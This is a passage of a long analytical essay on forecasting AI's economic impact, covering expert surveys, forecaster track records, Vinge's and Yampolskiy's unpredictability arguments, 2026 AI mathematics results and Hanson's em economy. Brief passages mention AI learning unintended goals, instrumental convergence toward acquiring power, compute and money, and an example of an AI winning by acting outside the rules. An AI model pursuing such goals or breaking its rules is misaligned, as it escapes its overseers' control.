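| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts in the survey comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast the economy would grow with a given level of AI. Disagreement between economists accounts for much less, and almost all of it is about the effects of AI rather than its progress. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI is larger for labour force participation in 2050, where it accounts for 40 percent of the variance among economists and 62 percent among AI experts.

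The 0.3 percent is less informative than it looks, because the economists expect rapid AI progress to add too little growth for disagreement about its likelihood to be the larger part of the variance. The published figures imply that they expect only about 1 point more growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario than otherwise, compared with 5.36 points for A and B. Even if half the economists were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, this disagreement would contribute a variance of only 1² × 0.5² = 0.25. Their actual disagreement about growth within scenarios contributes 0.36.

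### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which collects 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve fall between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

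The assumptions behind these forecasts mostly support him. Epoch AI's model, like Korinek and Suh's scenario, has AI taking over most or all work within about two decades. The low forecasts assume much weaker AI. Goldman Sachs, for example, left out robots and outdoor work.

But the collection is weak evidence about what forecasters believe. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method, and economists at the Penn Wharton Budget Model used his figure for the share of exposed tasks worth automating. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a productivity gain based on earlier estimates, including Goldman Sachs's. The collection therefore contains fewer than 14 independent opinions. A model's results can also differ from what its author expects. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, does not personally expect 30 percent growth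 in the United States over the next ten years.

Economists also disagree about what very capable AI would do. Jones and Tonetti, for example, calculated that free cognitive work would raise output by only 18 percent in total. In the survey, the gap between economists' and AI experts' median growth forecasts for the late 2040s widens from 0.5 percentage points unconditionally to 1.8 points in the rapid scenario, where both groups are told to assume the same AI. If they disagreed only about how capable AI will become, the gap should have narrowed.

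This test would be stronger if the scenarios, which describe AI at the end of 2030, also specified its abilities over the next twenty years. Two people who accept the rapid scenario can still disagree about how good AI will be in 2045, and the researchers' method counts the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The forecasts for 2030 have a different problem because they cover growth only up to the beginning of that year, almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. The economy would therefore have had little time to use the most capable systems.

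Respondents could also imagine different things when they read the same scenario. Each scenario combined software with robots, and "rapid" covered everything from just above moderate progress to far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small. Respondents whose written reasons departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

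The rapid scenario may also be too mild to represent what people at AI companies expect. It assumed only that AI would be as cheap as human workers, and an employer saves nothing by replacing a worker with a robot that costs the same per hour. Firms could still gain by adding more robots than the number of workers they could hire, but the booms in models of explosive growth require machines that are much cheaper than workers. When pooling the answers, the researchers also counted growth forecasts above 10 percent as 10 percent to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance, so an AI expert's forecast of 30 percent would have counted as 10.

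Some respondents may not have imagined the world that the rapid scenario describes. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks that "things would go bananas". If economists in the survey read the rapid scenario but answered for a milder world, some of the apparent disagreement about economics is disagreement about AI.

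Karger and colleagues make a convincing case that, among the economists they surveyed, different odds of rapid AI progress explain little of the spread in forecasts. Their result is much weaker evidence about why a typical economist disagrees with someone who expects 30 percent growth, because hardly anyone in the survey expected growth that high.

### Anchoring on the charts

The survey showed respondents a chart of past values next to each question, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have kept their forecasts too close to those values. The unconditional growth forecasts are consistent with this. Growth had averaged 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years, and every group's median forecast for the next five was 2.4 or 2.5 percent.

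In the rapid scenario, the economists' growth forecasts imply that GDP will more than double between 2025 and 2050, but they expect the median household's income to rise only about a quarter, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000. Perhaps they think nearly all the gains will go to the rich. Or they may have extended each chart separately, since median American income has grown more slowly than GDP for decades. Giving the charts to a random half of respondents would help distinguish these explanations.

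If the economists anchored their forecasts to past values, the survey contains less independent evidence about AI than the opinions of 69 economists would suggest. The forecasts could still be right, because staying close to past values is often good forecasting.

### The record on AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political questions, and their record on AI is much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accuracy, unlike the 2026 survey, and 38 of its questions had been settled by mid-2025, including four about AI's test scores. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to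 the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

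The experts did better, but they too gave most of their probability to slower progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a separate exercise that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters were both too cautious in the first year. By the second, the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

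The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. In these cases they overestimated how quickly people would build and improve expensive equipment. Adopting AI across an economy is more like that task than like passing a mathematics test.

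Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favor such rules. The rules' record is a reason to take the survey's 2.5 percent forecast seriously for the next few years, since they would give a similar figure. It provides little support for the forecasts under rapid progress, which depend on whether the trend will break.

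### Predicting the effects of AI on work

Economists have made the opposite mistake when predicting how AI would affect people's work. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers chose 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Economists expected AI to cut the time per task by 39 percent, machine-learning experts expected 38 percent, and the programmers expected 24 percent. With AI, the tasks took 19 percent longer, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

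After the trial, the programmers still mistakenly thought AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. People's impressions of their own productivity are therefore poor evidence for economic forecasts, even when they know the work well.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the original trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower), and 47 new programmers finished 4 percent faster (from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower). Both intervals include no effect.

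METR considers these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and AI likely helps most on those tasks. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Some participants ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, so they could not say how long each task had taken.

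The economists were wrong about the tools of early 2025, but this trial does not show whether 39 percent would be too high for later ones. It also covered only expert programmers, and a forecaster who overestimates their gain may still underestimate the gain to the whole economy. Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do and overestimated how much it would help at first, and these errors push a growth forecast in opposite directions.

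Official statistics will show whether the economy grew by 2.5 percent a year up to 2030, but not how fast it would have grown without AI. METR could at least compare programming tasks done with and without AI, until programmers became unwilling to work without it.

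## Deep Blue and the prediction of more capable minds

In the survey's rapid scenario, AI completes years of research in days or weeks. Economists who forecast growth in that world must predict the effects of minds more capable than their own. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that anyone could do this. When he tried a story on a similar theme as a young writer, the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

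In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the "Singularity", a point "where our old models must be discarded". He came to think that forecasters had the same problem as science-fiction writers, who already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He was still willing to forecast the lead-up to the Singularity. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he expected machines to take over increasingly high-level jobs, eventually causing lasting unemployment.

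### The argument from chess

The usual argument for Vinge's view uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play those moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Since you can't play that well, you can't predict all its moves.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of ideas about AI, limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. The argument does not apply to tic-tac-toe, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and even a vastly more intelligent opponent could not surprise them.

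The argument also depends on how much time the predictor has. One reader of the Arbital entry asked whether a person could work out Deep Blue's moves on paper by following its program line by line. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person checking one position a second would need over 1,100 years for a single move, while another Deep Blue would need about three minutes. Forecasters with a capable AI of their own could therefore predict more than they could unaided, though they would have to take much of its answer on trust.

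### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents a version of this argument as a formal proof. Anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the proof concludes that nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

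The contradiction follows only if the person can predict every decision. A beginner can often see that Deep Blue is about to recapture a piece, because any other move would be absurd. Even if he correctly guesses 35 of its 40 moves in a game, he can't play like Deep Blue, because the other five may decide the result. Yampolskiy's definition allows for this, because he claims only that nobody can predict the specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

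The proof also assumes that the person gets no help. If a machine truthfully announced each move a minute in advance, a child could predict every move without being good at chess.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample, because the gap can be enormous without producing any surprise. He also concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever. His proof alone does not establish this, since a programmer who cannot predict any of a chess program's moves can still show that they will all be legal. Outside chess, it is much harder to define the equivalent of an illegal move.

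This does not rule out predicting results. Yampolskiy agrees, and compares an intelligent system's behaviour to a physical process whose outcome we can predict without following each atom.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

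where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

As the gap in skill between two chess players widens, the weaker player finds it harder to predict the opponent's next move but easier to predict who will win. This is called Vingean uncertainty. A player facing an opponent rated 800 points higher may have no idea which moves the opponent will make, yet can expect to score about one point in a hundred games.

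A forecast of a chess game's result does not have to be built up from forecasts of the moves. An imaginary player called RandomBlue illustrates this. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down the probability that it will make each legal move. RandomBlue then chooses its own moves at random, using those probabilities. In any given position, you therefore assign the same probabilities to both players' next moves.

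Over a whole game you should expect very different things. Suppose that in each position you give 90 percent to the sound moves and 10 percent to the blunders, because you can't quite tell them apart. RandomBlue's chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is

0.9^40 ≈ 1.5 percent

Deep Blue will probably get through a game without a blunder, because it can tell good moves from bad ones. A forecaster's probabilities for its moves can be perfectly calibrated without making that distinction. For example, White has 20 legal opening moves, and someone who gives each a 5 percent chance is well calibrated even if they know nothing about chess.

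The right response to a surprising move also depends on which player made it. An opponent should suspect a trap if Deep Blue gives up its queen for no visible reason, but should take the queen if RandomBlue does the same.

The formula needs a rating gap, however, and players' ratings come from their past games. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996 and, after IBM had improved it, won the second by only 3½ to 2½. The formula gives that winning score for a rating lead of about 58 points, so the odds in the second match were close to even beforehand. Today's best chess programs would be clear favorites against the best human players. Their ratings are roughly 800 points higher, although the two groups seldom play each other.

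### From the chessboard to the economy

Someone who bets on a strong chess program also knows that it is trying to win, that neither side can change the rules, and that only one side can win. An economy with many capable AI systems mostly lacks these features.

The first difficulty is that a system's goal may be unclear. A retailer can tell a pricing system to maximise profit, but the prices that maximise profit this quarter differ from those that maximise it over ten years. Yampolskiy points out that people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. A system may also learn a slightly different goal in training than its makers intended.

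Firms can also change the rules they operate under. A firm can lobby for a new law, invent a new kind of contract or move its headquarters, whereas no move in chess changes how the bishop moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the game, unless it acts outside the game, for example by finding a way to send a radio signal and paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

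An economy seldom has a single winner, since trade can leave both sides better off and a price war can ruin both. Thousands of AI systems competing with one another may also be more like evenly matched chess players than like Deep Blue against an amateur. The Elo formula gives two players with equal ratings an expected score of 0.50 each, however strong they are. Competition might still make some economic totals predictable, if rational agents are easier to model than people.

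A forecaster who knows the goal, the rules and the winner could still miss what people most want to know. A spectator who is sure that Deep Blue will win can't say how many pawns will be left on the board, because Deep Blue chooses moves to win and keeps pawns only when they help it do so. Wages, rents and the survival of small towns could likewise be by-products of an AI system's pursuit of its goal. An AI system that runs a logistics company to maximise profit will probably make it more profitable, but whether the company then employs more drivers or none depends on the details of a plan that nobody has seen.

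### Limits, scarcity and common aims

Physical laws constrain any agent. Chemistry will not turn lead into gold, and nothing we know of allows a signal to travel faster than light. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that forecasters can make progress by ruling out possibilities. People can sometimes find such limits long before anyone builds the relevant technology. In 1982, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

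Scarcity also persists, because only one bidder can own a given plot in central London, however clever the bidders are. The plot will probably cost more if everyone becomes richer. The same applies to anything in fixed supply, though a forecaster can be wrong about what is fixed, as someone in 1850 might have been about whale oil.

Agents with different final goals may also have the same intermediate goals. A system that designs drugs and one that trades shares could both benefit from more electricity, computing power and money. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. An explorer who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that it carried electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Likewise, an economist can forecast strong demand for electricity from AI-run firms without knowing what those firms will sell.

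Yampolskiy overstates the case by calling these intermediate goals universal. For example, an AI bookkeeper whose only goal is to finish the month's accounts has little use for more electricity than it already gets.

Forecasters can predict much less about new goods, strategies and institutions. Arbital gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they would not recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would lack the physics to see why it works. Institutions can be just as hard to foresee. A merchant of that period could have guessed that later merchants would still want to share the risk of a voyage, but he is unlikely to have guessed that they would do it through companies whose owners can sell their shares to strangers and are not liable for the company's debts.

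### Hanson and Vinge in 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on how much Vinge's wall limits prediction of the future. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge then replied, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list.

Hanson objected most to the word "unknowable". Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general languages, logic and a developed science of computation. A mind that can think abstractly can learn something about a more capable one, even if slowly. He thought the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looks, with no point beyond which prediction is impossible. He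 complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. He later wrote a long forecast of an economy of copied minds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom added that the strong claim would make planning pointless. If nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence, nobody would have a reason to prefer one way of building it to another.

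Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his position in a milder form, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and called this version still very credible. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong version, but had come to find a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person and draws on extraordinarily good intuition.

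Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, then complained that the milder wording was hard to dispute, writing that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint was fair, because it is hard to say what would refute "less understandable", whereas a single useful prediction about a superhuman world would refute "unknowable". The milder claim gives forecasters a reason to widen their ranges but no way to work out by how much.

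Vinge's list of symptoms was more useful. In his replies he wrote that progress would probably stall if programmers kept building very large systems by conventional engineering. If they turned to "non-deterministic, biological approaches" instead, he thought the Singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train on examples rather than program line by line, became the leading approach to AI after 2012. Vinge had forecast this kind of machine well without knowing how anyone would build it.

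### Limits that apply to any forecaster

Some obstacles to prediction exist regardless of who is smarter. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem covers simple programs as well as intelligent ones, but people can still prove things about a particular program. He also cites Stephen Wolfram's view that we can learn what some processes will do only by running them. But Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied such processes, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that they could often predict the large-scale pattern while ignoring the small-scale detail.

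Forecasters inside the economy they are predicting have a further problem, related to Popper's point that no predictor can work out its own future results in advance. If two rival firms each have a computer that models the whole market, each model has to include the other firm's computer. Each machine would then have to simulate the other one simulating it, and so on without end, so at least one of them has to use an approximation.

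A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. Suppose a firm reads a forecast of whether it will enter a market and always does the opposite. No forecast the firm reads can be right, however intelligent the forecaster is, although one kept from the firm could be.

Large groups are easier to predict. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Suppose officials announce that x percent of drivers will take a bridge, and the actual share is 80 − 0.6x percent because some drivers avoid the expected traffic. If the officials announce 80 percent, only 32 percent come, but a forecast of 50 percent is correct. A correct forecast always exists if the reaction changes smoothly with the announcement, though the officials need to know how drivers react to find it. They could learn this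 by trial and error for a bridge, but economic forecasters have fewer chances to practise.

### The 2026 results in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test this because it resembles chess more than an economy does. The goal is to prove or disprove a statement, the rules of logic stay the same, and computers can check a proof if it is written in a formal language.

In 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, describes OpenAI's announcement on 8 September of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered its Millennium Prizes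 in 2000. On 20 November the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models solved a second by proving the Riemann hypothesis. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems, alone or with people, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

Most forecasters had expected slower progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters. In November 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem at 38 percent (isinlor 2020). By mid-2026, the median date among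 the 17 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035.

Some of this caution came from the wording of the questions. The Metaculus question about dates required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. FRI's question required the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, which it does only after publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom FRI interviewed, gave 40 percent for 2030 but only 2 percent for 2027 because of the two-year rule. His 2 percent forecast will probably score very well, even though AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026.

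The most accurate forecast of the date came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. According to Mayland, Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested it was Navier–Stokes. The solution came about 20 months later, from a different company. Mayland said his own forecast depended most on how seriously he took Hassabis. Hassabis had a commercial reason to be optimistic, and outsiders had no good way to tell how much of his estimate was based on what he knew.

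A few mathematicians also judged the pace well once they had seen a strong result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) includes a bet that progress was not about to plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. The bet assumed that the models would keep getting cheaper to run. Within five months OpenAI had released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 on average.

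It was harder to forecast which problems AI would solve. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had been on questions posed by Erdős. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey from the same month, found that papers using AI on open problems were highly concentrated in a few fields. The results that OpenAI released on 6 October covered most broad areas of mathematics, whereas anyone extending the earlier pattern would have predicted continued concentration.

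Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent. A forecaster could also have reasonably guessed that most would be counterexamples, since a machine can search through many candidates. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which fully or partly solved about 9 percent of them. Someone who had the list and knew that success rate in advance would still have had to guess which problems the model would solve.

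The importance of a problem also didn't predict whether AI would help solve it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes a set of 49 open problems that mathematicians graded in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". By autumn 2026, AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved another five, including one from each of the top two grades.

The methods and intermediate steps surprised people most. The Riemann hypothesis (RH) is the conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on a single line. Before October, nobody had proved that any strip of fixed width beside that line was free of them. One of OpenAI's papers proved that a quarter of the region where they could lie contains none. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this a result that "no one ever imagined would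 be proved without also getting RH". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had considered it "complete science fiction". Many experts seem never to have thought of this path at all, rather than to have given it a low probability.

Yet mathematicians could recognise much of the work once they saw it. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The work is more like a grandmaster's move that other players had overlooked than like an air conditioner shown to people in the eleventh century, who would not have understood how it worked.

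The results fit the chess example only in part. The methods were harder to foresee than the overall success, as Vingean uncertainty would suggest. But most forecasters misjudged the overall success too, because they didn't know how strong the systems were about to become. Before 2026, mathematicians were like spectators at Kasparov's second match against Deep Blue, with no reliable rating for the machine. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) attributes the misjudgment to poor mental models of what future systems will be able to do, and regards test scores as the best available guide to the pace of progress. It also mentions mathematicians who expected the big AI companies to lose interest in mathematics soon.

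Strength can also change quickly after people have measured it. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic announced on 9 November that the same job took 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast.

Even an economist who had foreseen every one of these proofs could have added little to a growth forecast. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, but the economist would also have to predict which ones, and in what industry.

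## Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of copied minds

In 1998, Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that a world with superhuman minds would be unknowable. His later book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed attempt to forecast the economy of such a world with ordinary social science. The book assumes that engineers will one day scan a human brain finely enough to simulate it on a computer, cell by cell. Hanson calls the simulation an "em", short for emulation. An em thinks, talks and works like the person whose brain was scanned, but it is also a computer file, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can copy it, pause it, or run it a thousand times faster than a biological brain.

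This premise avoids much of the problem of predicting more capable minds. Ems are human, so what economists and psychologists know about people should mostly apply to them, whereas nobody can say what an alien intelligence would want. Hanson forecast the ems' cities, careers, love affairs and swear words. According to a quotation in the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex review of the book, Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent overall. If the book is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply that he gave the assumptions roughly a one-in-three chance of holding.

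Ems look less likely now. Hanson expected them in about a century, before AI reached human level. AI experts he had asked informally thought their fields had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level AI in 20 years, and at that rate it would take another 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside published surveys of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI within 50 years, and had asked no neuroscientists how long emulation would take. AI has since advanced far faster than Hanson's experts implied. But much of his economic analysis could still apply, because it requires only that firms can copy workers, and they can copy AI systems too.

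### From cheap copies to low wages

Suppose firms employ 1,000 accountants at $60,000 a year, and would employ twice as many at half the pay. One good accountant lets a company scan her brain. Renting the hardware to run a copy of her costs $6,000 a year.

| Accountants at work, including copies | Yearly pay that firms offer | Profit from adding one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 |
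| 2,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| 5,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| 10,000 | $6,000 | none |

Copying stops being profitable when pay falls to $6,000. Human accountants then earn $6,000 too, which will not cover their food and rent. If hardware prices halve, pay also halves. Thomas Malthus described a similar mechanism in 1798, but it works more slowly in humans, whose populations take decades to double. One good accountant willing to work on these terms is enough, because her copies can fill every post. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of a few exceptionally productive people.

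Wages fall to the rental price of the hardware that runs the copies, which may be well above the cost of making it. If copies multiply faster than factories can build chips, chip owners can charge high rents, and wages will stay higher for a while.

Ems on these wages would not necessarily be miserable. They need no food, never fall ill, and can live in virtual luxury for almost nothing. Alexander describes an employer who gives one em a holiday every day and makes a thousand copies of it each morning. Each copy remembers a life of leisure, works for one day, and is then deleted. He also calculates that an em could retire on $10. If running at normal speed costs $100 a year, running at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents a year, which a $10 bond paying 1 percent annually would cover forever.

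Hanson's growth forecast follows from the same premise. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, but an em economy can add workers as fast as its factories build computers. He noted that machine shops take one to three months to make machines equivalent to the ones they contain. For the rest of the book he assumed the economy doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year.

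Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, calls this the book's "single craziest claim" in his Bet On It blog post *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his own blog Overcoming Bias, that the same argument would have ruled out the much faster growth that came with farming and then with industry. History shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but the machine-shop figure leaves out mines, power stations and buildings. If the economy needed any of these in proportion to its size, and that input took a year to double, the economy could not keep doubling every month.

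### Which people would be copied

Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2016 that "the entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated" and that no standard academic theory predicts which. He expects employers to copy the most docile and hard-working people they can find and to keep the copies as slaves. In a later post on Bet On It, he argues that, apart from law and morality, employers leave workers free only because they can't tell what each one is capable of. An employer of ems could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and demand as much from all the others. Caplan says that if he is right, at least 90 percent of the book's details are wrong.

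Hanson thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by threats of pain. Such threats seem to work only for routine physical labour. He also notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week in the early nineteenth century, yet we still understand them by comparing them with people today. Hanson writes in *Caplan Debate Status* that he then read the economic literature on slavery and still found no rationale for Caplan's claim.

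Neither economist has evidence about the relevant case, because today's most productive people can quit and no employer has ever been able to choose one worker from billions and copy her. But their disagreement barely affects the forecast of labour costs. A free em earns just enough to rent its hardware, and the owner of an enslaved em pays the same rent, so a year of accounting costs $6,000 either way. The disagreement matters much more for how ems would live, which is what most of the book is about.

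Alexander points out that employers could also edit the ems they copied. They might give an em the focus of a stimulant drug without its side effects, or control what it finds rewarding. After enough editing, ems would no longer be human in the sense that Hanson's method requires, and he would again have to predict the behavior of alien minds. Hanson assumes that only modest changes will be possible. But he also expects the em era to last a year or two of calendar time, which fast ems would experience as thousands of years, and someone would probably learn how to make larger changes in that time.

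In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) calls Hanson's book by far the most detailed description of an em world and welcomes its use of social science, which most writers on the subject neglect. Baum finds some of the extrapolation strained. For example, Hanson supports the claim that ems would still benefit from gathering in cities by citing a popular article about the size of Amazon's data centres.

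Other critics distrust social science. When Hanson complained about them on Overcoming Bias, readers replied that many published findings fail to replicate and that researchers mostly study people in rich Western countries. One reader accepted the economics but doubted the sociology, saying he expected economics to describe extraterrestrials but did not expect them to form couples. This distinction seems sensible, because the wage forecast requires only a few capable ems who will work for the cost of their hardware. Forecasting em friendships depends on whether today's findings about friendship would hold for people who have thousands of copies of themselves.

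### Errors in long chains of reasoning

As with Moll and Imas's five conditions for double-digit growth, a forecast built on a chain of steps fails if any of them does. With ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the steps before it, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent

Each added detail makes a forecast less likely, but readers easily miss this because each step sounds plausible by itself and the detail makes the forecast more vivid.

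Hanson may answer that many of his claims do not depend on one another. Suppose three assumptions, each 90 percent likely given the others, support a hundred further claims. Each claim is 60 percent likely if the assumptions hold and wrong if they don't. The chance that all hundred claims are right is practically zero, but the expected number of correct claims is

0.9^3 × 0.6 × 100 ≈ 44

A forecast with 44 correct claims out of a hundred could be very useful to someone who wants a rough guide to an unfamiliar world. Hanson's own figure of 30 percent is also an estimate of the share of claims that are correct.

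Caplan graded 23 claims from random pages in half of the sections of *The Age of Em* and concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of these claims, including two that he thought Caplan had misread, and counted disagreements on 12 of the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Hanson calculates that without this belief, Caplan would have marked only 31 percent of the claims wrong. Hanson counted no disagreement on the remaining seven claims, so a critic can reject his view of ems and still accept some of the book's claims. Caplan chose the claims and Hanson did the final count, so neither percentage is a neutral measure of accuracy.

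### Wages without emulation

Economists have since studied what happens to wages when machines can do everything people do, without assuming that the machines are copies of human minds. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do harder tasks over time. If there is no limit to how hard human work can be, and enough of it is very hard, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Hanson's world has a limit, because an em can do any mental work that a person can.

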